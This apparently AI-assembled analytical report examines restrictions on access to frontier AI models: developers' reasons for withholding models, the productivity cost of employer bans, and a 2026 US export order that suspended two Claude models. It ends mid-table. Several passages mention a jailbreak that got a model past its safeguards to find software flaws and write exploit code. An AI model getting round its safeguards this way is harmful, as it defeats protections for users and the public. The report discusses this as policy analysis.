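A developer may withhold a model because it considers release unsafe, because it lacks the chips to serve it, or because it wants to use the model while competitors can't. Siegler raises the cynical possibility that developers were trying to limit their spending before going public. One decision can serve all these purposes, and a company will naturally mention the most respectable one. But each reason leads to different behaviour, some of which outsiders can see.

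| Reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The developer names failed tests, restricts its own staff and releases after a fix | Staff use the model as freely as before |
| Scarce chips | Prices are high, usage limits are tight, and release follows new capacity | The developer has chips to spare but still sells the model to nobody |
| Advantage | Staff use the model heavily, and release follows a rival's catching up | The developer limits its own research or gives the model to potential rivals |

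Restrictions on a developer's own staff are the most informative sign of its motives, because they give up the advantage the company might be accused of seeking. OpenAI moved Astra to more secure research environments in August and cut the computing power it gave to models of that class. Dylan Patel, who was complaining about the slowdown, said Astra wasn't in wide use inside the company. This is good evidence that safety was a real motive, though it doesn't exclude others. The head of OpenAI's Codex later called the unreleased Astra a great competitive advantage, but OpenAI could have benefited from the delay without having chosen it for that reason.

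The specific failures and the late cancellation also suggest that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. Outsiders would know more if OpenAI said how many employees kept using the model after the cancellation, and for what. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer that takes this seriously should restrict some internal uses of a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

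Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic said it withheld the model because of its hacking ability. *Stratechery* accepted that the danger was real but noted that Anthropic was already short of chips for its existing customers, and that keeping Mythos from the public would also prevent distillation and protect Anthropic's prices. Cheap distilled copies would take customers from Anthropic and give other companies a reason to bid for the same chips.

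The later releases are consistent with both safety concerns and a shortage of chips. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set its filters to block too much so that it could release the model quickly and safely. A company that only wanted to keep the model for itself would have had no reason to hurry. The high price and the short trial period for subscribers suggest that chips were scarce. The shortage may have eased by November, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a 20% price cut and faster output, though a more efficient model could also explain both changes. A chip shortage is also a poor explanation for why a developer would sell a model to no one, because it could ration chips by charging more.

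The best-documented case of secrecy for competitive advantage involves research information rather than a model. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's review so as not to help rivals. Since the company considers what rivals could gain from a disclosure, it probably does the same when deciding whether to release a model, though no public document shows it delaying one for this reason.

A developer's records from before it decided to withhold a model would be better evidence of its reasons than explanations it gave later. Useful records would include the tests a model must pass for release, the date staff first used it, the number of staff with access and the share of computing power it uses. Without these records, outsiders can watch what the developer does when one condition changes. For example, Anthropic's internal model from September scored higher than Fable 5.2, the best Claude model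 on sale in early December. If Anthropic gets a large supply of new chips in 2027 and still doesn't sell that model or a successor at least as good, a chip shortage will be hard to believe as the reason. If it releases such a model within days of a rival matching it, without any new safeguards, it will also be hard to believe that safety was the reason for holding it back.

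## What does an organisation lose when its staff cannot use the strongest models?

Some employers ban their staff from using models that the developer would sell them. The employer then loses the difference between what its staff would produce with the banned model and what they produce with the best substitute it allows. People often overstate this loss by comparing the banned model with no AI at all.

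### The cost of a ban

Suppose a team produces 100 units of work a month without AI, 120 with the tool its employer permits and 130 with a better tool that the employer bars. The ban costs 10 units a month, which is 7.7% of the 130 the team could produce. In general, if the permitted tool raises output by s and the barred tool raises it by b,

share of attainable output lost = (b − s) / (1 + b).

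The barred tool's seller could truthfully advertise a 30% gain, but this team already gets two-thirds of that gain from the tool it has.

| Gain from the permitted tool | Gain from the barred tool | Attainable output lost |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the employer bans all AI | 30% | 23.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 30% | 7.7% |
| 28% | 30% | 1.5% |

A ban gets more expensive whenever the barred model improves and the permitted one doesn't, even if the employer never changes its rules.

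Most studies of AI and productivity compare people who have AI with people who have none, so they estimate b or s alone. Subtracting one study's result from another's is unreliable because the studies cover different people doing different work.

### AI compared with no AI

The best-known trial found that AI slowed people down. From February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work through 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so an employer that had banned AI for this work would have finished it sooner. The programmers didn't notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated how much AI helped by about 40 percentage points.

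METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten returning programmers and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown (METR, 2026). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and other people refused to take part.

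*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. If the missing tasks were like those in the 12% group, including them would have raised the average but left it far below the speed-ups people report in surveys.

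METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. Speed can increase more than value because people also use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. The median respondent would also have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, though METR considers this weak evidence.

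Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly programmers misjudged AI's effect in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who, on two or more questions, claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial outside the software industry. The company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of Claude Code, its coding agent, and followed them and a control group for six months. The scientists with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. The offer also raised AI use only modestly, with 42% of the group using AI for data analysis, compared with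 35% of the control group. The 14% average therefore includes people who made little use of the tool, and regular users may have gained more.

### A better tool compared with the next best

Microsoft engineers had been using the company's GitHub Copilot for years when, in early 2026, many also got Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that work from the command line. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that engineers who took up either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Merging a pull request adds a proposed change to a program's code. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study.

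This is closer to the loss from a ban because the engineers already had older AI tools. If Microsoft had allowed only those, the adopters would have merged about 19% fewer pull requests (0.24 / 1.24). But engineers chose whether to adopt, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers worked out what adopters would have done without the agents. The researchers also warn that the number of merged pull requests isn't the same as the value they deliver.

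In one natural experiment, programmers lost access to only the best model. From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a US export-control order took Claude Fable 5 away from all customers, three days after its release. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in those three days with a control group of 8,908 Claude Opus 4.8 users. Fable 5 had helped with 82% of the first group's pull requests before the suspension, but helped with fewer than 1% during it. Most of the group's work moved to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a well-known coding benchmark.

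The share of pull requests they merged within a week barely changed. It was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five upgrades from one Claude model to the next, and the share merged fell by an average of 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

The measure leaves little room for improvement, however. These programmers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, programmers had merged their own changes 95% of the time, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied. A better model could have produced cleaner code or solved harder problems without changing the share of pull requests merged.

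Merged pull requests are a more informative measure, but Hua counted them only for the upgrades. Programmers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. In the worked example, the barred tool produces 8.3% more than the permitted one (130 against 120), which is inside that interval. So the study makes a very large effect on everyday programming unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that a ban would reduce output by 7.7%.

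After the suspension ended, Fable 5 was again the best model available to the group, but it helped with only 27% of the group's pull requests. Most of the work went to other models. Price may be part of the reason, since Anthropic charged much more for Fable 5 than for Opus.

METR's pilot experiment suggests the opposite. Participants worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, so losing Fable 5 would have made them about 44% slower. The results differ partly because Opus 4.6 is older than the model that Hua's programmers fell back on. METR's participants also had the harder task of making a program run as fast as possible, where a better model could always improve the result. Hua suggests that the tasks programmers usually give to agents may already be within the fallback model's ability.

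If both results are right, the cost depends on how much of the work is hard enough for the better model to matter. Suppose it makes staff 1.8 times as fast on a share p of their work, measured by the time that work takes with the permitted model, and makes no difference to the rest. Then

speed lost to the ban = p × (1 − 1/1.8) = 0.44p.

A team that spent a tenth of its time on hard problems would lose 4.4%, and one that spent half its time on them would lose 22%. An employer could estimate this share, p, by asking staff to record the tasks on which the permitted model fails.

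### From more code to more profit

A company can produce more code without finishing more work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it late or not at all, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks and projects the firm completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

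Code review offset much of the gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton checked whether the firms had simply moved on to bigger tasks and found no sign of it.

Chen and Stratton's results suggest why many firms would see little effect on profit. To profit from AI, a firm has to sell more, charge more or spend less. The firms did not clearly complete more work, and they had to pay for the tools. Total employment did not fall detectably, and the data rule out a decline of more than 2.9%. However, Chen and Stratton did not measure profit, and better software could raise it without an increase in the number of completed tasks.

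At a firm like these, even a ban on all coding agents would reduce completed work by at most 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11%. Barring only the best agent would reduce it by less. The loss could grow once the firm fixes its review process, because more of the extra code would then become finished work.

### Skill in using a model

The same tool helps some people far more than others. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions run by seven of its technical staff in January. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time saving ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

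That is almost a ninefold difference between users of one tool, compared with a 1.8-fold difference between two models in METR's pilot. Skill doesn't explain all of it, because the seven people did different work and the estimates cover only tasks for which they used Claude Code. But a company whose staff are at the low end would probably gain more from having them copy its best users than from buying a better model.

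The output lost to a ban can also grow over time, because staff miss the chance to get better at using the stronger tool. Suppose a team gets a 20% gain from a permitted tool it knows well, but would get only 15% from a stronger tool in the first month because it hasn't learned to use it. The team loses no output to the ban that month. If practice would have raised the stronger tool's gain to 30%, the team later produces less than it could have, and it will still have to learn the tool when the employer lifts the ban.

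People seem to pick up new tools from colleagues. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had used it. Some of this may be because colleagues often do similar work. Even so, an employer that grants exceptions to a few scattered people will probably get less out of a tool than one that opens it to a whole team.

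### Google and Amazon

Google wants its engineers to use its own model, Gemini. Telecomlive's *Google tells software engineers that they need permission to…* reports that engineering vice-president Megan Kacholia told them in a June email to use only internal models for coding. In April 2026, most staff still couldn't use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The reason was security, according to the Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, and employees with a business case could ask for an exception.

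Google also had a commercial reason. Business Today (2026) quoted its spokesperson as saying that employees' use of the company's own coding tools was "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development". When engineers use Gemini and complain about its mistakes, the people who build it learn what to fix. An engineer who switches to Claude may get more done that day but stops providing this feedback.

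Some teams at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, were allowed to use Claude. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026) describes the friction this caused, especially as Google was pressing staff to use AI and tying AI use to performance reviews. One proposed solution was to take Claude away from everyone, and several engineers reportedly threatened to leave. Losing them could have harmed Google far more than a few per cent drop in output.

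In September 2026 Google gave all its engineers access to Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, its development platform, with a quota for each user, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026). Gemini remained the main model. Google said in a statement quoted in RedUSERS's *Google libera Claude para sus ingenieros* (2026) that other companies' models play a supporting role in special cases. Anthropic was already selling a stronger model, Fable 5.1, to the public.

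A quota can avoid most of the losses from a ban if engineers save the stronger model for problems on which Gemini fails. In the calculation above, a team whose work is one-tenth hard problems needs the stronger model for only that tenth. Google could measure the effect by comparing engineers who got Claude in September with the DeepMind teams that already had it, but no such measurement is public.

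Amazon, which sells its own coding tools, began letting staff use Claude and Codex earlier in 2026. The blog post *Google finally giving engineers Claude feels more honest than heroic* (claudenews, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from employees but gives no details. No published figure shows what Amazon lost under the earlier restriction or what its engineers gained when it ended.

### Microsoft and Meta

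From late 2025, Microsoft gave certain divisions and individuals access to Claude Code alongside Copilot CLI, which is made by its subsidiary GitHub. Shortly after April 29, 2026, Microsoft told most engineers in an internal announcement that their Claude Code licences would end in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a 24% gain among adopters of both tools, but the engineers kept one of those tools, so the figure does not measure what they lost from this decision. The researchers also ended their study just before the announcement so that forced switching wouldn't distort the results. If Copilot CLI is nearly as good as Claude Code, the engineers lost little after the first weeks of getting used to it.

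In June 2026 Meta limited its employees' use of Claude Code and Codex for fear of distillation. A company that trains its own models can distil a competitor's by accident. If its engineers write code with Claude and the company later trains a model on that code, the new model learns partly from Claude's outputs, which could break the supplier's terms and expose the company to a lawsuit. A hospital or a bank that doesn't train models has much less reason to worry about this.

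Cost gave Meta another reason to cut back. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a *Fortune* report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The heaviest user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that user's tokens could have cost over $1.4 million, and the company's total would come to $300 million a month. Meta may have paid much less, since large customers can negotiate discounts and employees may have used cheaper models for some of their work.

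*Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reports that by October both companies wanted to rely less on outside AI. Neither has published data on how its cutbacks affected output. A company that spends heavily on outside AI could be better off with a slightly weaker model of its own, even if its engineers get less done. If the outside model adds $100 million more work a year than the company's own model but costs $150 million more to run, the company comes out $50 million a year ahead by dropping it.

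### Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs withdrew coding agents from most of its bankers and traders in October 2026. Its engineers kept their access, as did its "strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and programming. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) reports that the decision followed a review of productivity and risk. Traders had used the agents to monitor clients' trading, model market movements and prepare written material, and some were frustrated by the change.

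A coding agent can read files, write programs and run them, typically with the same permissions as the person using it. It is riskier on a trading desk than in the engineering department, where code usually goes through review and testing before it can affect anything important, because a trader's program may run on a computer that holds client information before anyone else has checked it.

The bank lost out too, because under the new rule a trader with an idea for a tool has to wait for an engineer. In July, Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised traders and bankers for building first versions of tools with AI and handing them to engineers to improve. But that arrangement also gave engineers more code to check, and Chen and Stratton found that work piles up at the checking stage. Goldman hasn't published the productivity findings of its review, so outsiders can't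 tell which effect was larger.

Bankers and traders can still use the bank's in-house assistant, which draws on models from several companies. It is a good substitute for drafting documents but not for building working programs, so some traders probably lose much more than others from the restriction.

Goldman had restricted Claude before for a legal reason. In April it removed the model from its internal platform for bankers in Hong Kong after a strict reading of its contract with Anthropic. JPMorgan did the same there in June. Goldman's Hong Kong staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, which limited the loss.

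### Unapproved use

Some employees will keep using a barred model through a personal account or on their own phone. The employer still gets part of the extra output, but it has no logs of what they typed and can't rely on the contract terms that would protect its data in a company account. Staff who find a good way to use the model also have a reason to keep it secret, so their colleagues don't learn from them.

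ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in spring 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-hosting site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet blocks rose at the same time, which may explain some of the recovery.

In METR's second trial, many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, even though they had agreed to the rules and were earning $50 an hour. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Employees under a ban might also put off the work that AI would help with most, and their employer would see the delay but not the reason for it.

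A ban can reduce output without reducing data leaks if staff keep using the model in secret. In a hypothetical example, staff continue a quarter of their barred use in secret, and each secret use is four times as likely to leak company data as use through an approved account. The total risk is then the same as if the employer had allowed the model (0.25 × 4 = 1). If the secret use also preserves a quarter of the extra output, the company still loses 5.8% of what it could produce.

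Employers can rarely measure unapproved AI use because people hide it, but they can make it less tempting by offering a good substitute and a quick way to ask for an exception. A ban on all AI leaves employees with no approved alternative, so it probably drives more of them to personal accounts than a ban on one supplier does.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

A restriction is financially worthwhile if the money it saves and the losses it prevents add up to more than the value of the output lost. Suppose 1,000 engineers would produce work worth $300 million a year with a barred model, and the ban reduces that by 7.7%, or $23 million. The barred model costs $5 million a year more than the permitted one, so the net loss is $18 million a year. If a serious leak would cost the company $400 million, the ban has to lower the yearly chance of one by 4.5 percentage points to break even.

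With a better substitute, the ban might cost only 1.5% of output, or about $4.5 million. The company would save at least that much by not paying for the model, even if the ban prevented no leaks. A company that relies on its staff's survey answers will estimate far larger losses from a ban than one that measures finished work, so the two could reasonably make opposite decisions about the same model.

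Security risks also depend on what a tool can access. An employer can often remove much of the danger by running an agent on a separate machine without client data, or by requiring a second person to review its code. These measures take some time, but staff can keep using the model. They don't help when a contract forbids using the model in a particular country, and they do little to reduce the risk of accidental distillation, which comes from what the company later does with the code.

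An organisation might also limit its use of the strongest models to avoid depending on a supplier that may raise its prices or lose the right to sell. Fable 5's users lost access overnight in June. In Hua's data, most of their work moved to Opus 4.8 within a day, with little visible effect, because they had a second model ready. An employer could get the same protection by keeping staff familiar with two suppliers' models, without barring either.

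## What happens when a government or developer decides who may use a model?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer. Until then, developers had mostly decided who could use their models. The episode is the best evidence of what happens when a government decides instead, although nobody has measured most of the costs.

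### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government over the release of frontier models. The order ruled out any mandatory licence. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to its security partners.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world.

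Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

Access came back in stages. On June 26, a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners, as the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

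| Who | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | Allowed from June 26 | Back on July 1 |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Allowed from June 26 | Allowed from June 30 |
| Other security partners, including foreign ones | Still under discussion on June 30 | Back on July 1 |
| Everyone else | Never on offer | Back on July 1 |

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with them, and a share of its computing power.

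### The disputed security reason

The government didn't publish its evidence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only orally.

Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, attackers could use models still on sale to get whatever the order denied them.

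But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they address only part of the concern. A jailbreak that yields something harmless may mean that a patient attacker would find a worse one, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant. Anthropic says it deliberately made Fable 5's filters overcautious so that a small breach would expose only harmless requests. When it restored the model, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities.

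Officials and their allies also gave different reasons for the order. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" a jailbreak and called the matter "easily resolved", according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Better government defences would address the first concern, and a better filter would address the second. As part of the settlement, Anthropic supplied a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding.

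Some observers suspected the order was retaliation because, earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Two weeks later the government also pressed OpenAI to limit a release, which counts against the idea that it only wanted to punish Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

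Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's finding would score low on the first, which isn't surprising because Anthropic drew up the scale after the dispute. Still, an agreed scale would at least have given the two sides something specific to argue about.

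### How a prompt can count as an export

US export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer in San Francisco opens Fable 5, Anthropic has, on the government's reading, exported it to France. The rules don't count green card holders as foreign persons, so an employee with a green card would probably have been unaffected.

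Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the usual public consultation. It has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* describes the breadth of the Anthropic directive as unprecedented.

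Lutnick's letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. That rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "release", because someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have it.

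Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release because users can copy much of its ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if somebody needs it to build a controlled item. But the letter named the two models and didn't mention any particular answers.

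The government's case is stronger for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology. Yet Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people the government exempted.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later, but it can still try to apply the same reading of the law to another model.

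### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the research it lost. If half its researchers went without their best model for two weeks and worked 44% more slowly, the slowdown METR's pilot experiment implies, the research staff as a whole would have lost about three days of work (0.5 × 0.44 × 14). The true loss was probably smaller, because the staff could still use a newer model than METR's comparison group had.

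The longer-term risk is that researchers leave. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China, but no figures show whether any did. A permanent rule could also hinder safety work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a foreign employee who tests an unreleased model for hacking or biological weapons knowledge may receive controlled information, and argues for vetting such people instead of excluding them.

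Hua's comparison suggests that customers lost little for ordinary programming. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had to do more than switch to Opus 4.8, and nobody has added up what the extra work cost. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool that called the models, reroute it, and check whether foreign staff or contractors could reach the models indirectly. Software that switches automatically to the newest model was especially exposed.

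Subscribers lost part of their two-week trial of Fable 5. They had access for the three days before the shutdown and for another week from July 1, when they could use only half their weekly allowance on it.

Rivals had a chance to win customers, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. No public data show how many people switched. OpenAI couldn't take full advantage because the government also delayed OpenAI's next model.

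The effect on Anthropic's finances is hard to see in its results. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that, in its share-offering prospectus, the company warned of reputational harm and said similar orders could follow. Its warning about "material revenue losses" concerned the government's actions in February, and the report gives no loss figure for June.

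Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls that a slowdown but blames causes other than the shutdown, including disappointing models, competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5's rules on keeping customer data. The shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so if anything it would have lowered that quarter's revenue and made third-quarter growth look better.

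These figures allow a rough estimate of the lost revenue. Second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or $2.3 billion for 18 days. If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, Anthropic lost at most $230 million. If all those customers had instead bought the same amount of Opus 4.8 at half the price, the loss would have been $115 million. The tenth is a guess, since the model had been on sale for only three days.

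FutureSearch, a forecasting company, left its median estimate of Anthropic's revenue for May 2027 unchanged after the ban. It lowered the chance of a share offering before May 21, 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and cut its pessimistic valuation from $750 billion to $627 billion. FutureSearch reversed most of these changes after the government lifted the order. The forecasts suggest that 18 days of lost sales were less worrying for investors than learning that the government could shut off Anthropic's best product.

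### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished review framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it introduced the model on June 26 to "a small group of trusted partners" and gave the government their names (*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI). The company argued that this kind of process should not become the default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "cyber defenders", whom early access is usually supposed to help.

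The administration approved a wide launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The 13-day delay applied to all three versions of the model, even Luna, which OpenAI had designed for speed. OpenAI hasn't said what it lost in sales.

OpenAI agreed to the limits voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to a company that refused a request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June order was an implicit threat to every developer. The think tank opposes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. The free-market R Street Institute also saw the June order, in *The Fable Fiasco*, as the mandatory approval system that the president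 had disavowed ten days earlier. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

The administration finished a written framework for reviewing frontier models on August 1 but didn't publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions outsiders couldn't answer, such as which models the framework covers and who may read it.

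A developer that has read the framework can run the government's tests during training and plan the launch around the review. One that hasn't may learn of a problem only after training ends, and then lose weeks of sales when, if Ball is right, a model earns the most. The uncertainty is worse for a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can't withdraw the model if the government objects later.

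The advantage may not be large so far. The framework is meant for the most capable models, which few small developers can build, and the two companies with documented delays in June were among the largest. No one has shown that a developer's ignorance of the framework delayed a launch. The government has already shown the framework to the companies best able to train their models to pass its tests, which weakens the case for keeping the tests secret to prevent such training.

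Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a government that approves early access for one political party's national committee but not the other's. A government could also delay one developer's model while approving a competitor's, and without published criteria, neither the delayed developer nor a court could easily tell whether safety was the reason.

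### Access that developers ration themselves

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview in April, and later Mythos 5, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Organisations join by invitation, and Anthropic chose ones that maintain important software.

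Members get a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any other, without the filters applied to other customers. A security consultant outside the programme can pay for Fable 5, but gets answers from Opus 4.8 whenever a request looks like hacking. Members also have a say in the rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working with Anthropic on the proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which could influence when a government steps in.

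An independent security researcher can qualify for OpenAI's similar programme, whereas Glasswing is built around organisations. OpenAI's approach reaches more of the people who find flaws in small open-source projects, but each extra user raises the risk that an attacker gets hold of an account. No public comparison shows how many serious flaws each programme's participants have fixed.

The June order gave the government a veto over Anthropic's list. Commerce approved just over 100 US organisations, about half the number in Glasswing, and foreign members had to wait. Anthropic had chosen organisations whose software mattered, and the government also considered which country they were from.

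### A head start or a privilege?

Early access is meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. They could expect a longer lead over criminals seeking an unfiltered equivalent, since Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A list of unfixed flaws mainly helps anyone who steals it, so a head start is useful only if companies fix the flaws in that time.

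This argument is strongest for companies whose software other people use. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including customers Anthropic never invited to the programme. But when a bank uses Mythos to check its private code, the bank itself gets most of the benefit, so a competing bank outside the programme has reason to complain.

The complaint about privilege is also partly justified within cybersecurity. Cisco sells security products, so a better tool for finding flaws may help it win business from a smaller competitor that has to use Opus 4.8. But several of Glasswing's members, including Google and Microsoft, develop their own AI models, and a company that wanted it mainly to protect its lead would be unlikely to invite them.

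The argument for giving some users a head start applies less well to GPT-5.6, because people use it for all kinds of work. Its trusted partners may have gained something commercially from their 13 days of early access. But if the new model sped up half of a partner's work by a factor of 1.8, as Fable 5 did for METR's participants, the partner would have gained less than four extra days of work. At the same rate, a six-month preview would add more than seven weeks. Short previews are therefore hard to call an economic privilege, but long ones would be, especially if models were improving quickly.

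### Who pays for a restriction

| Decision | Developer | Excluded customer | Excluded country |
|---|---|---|---|
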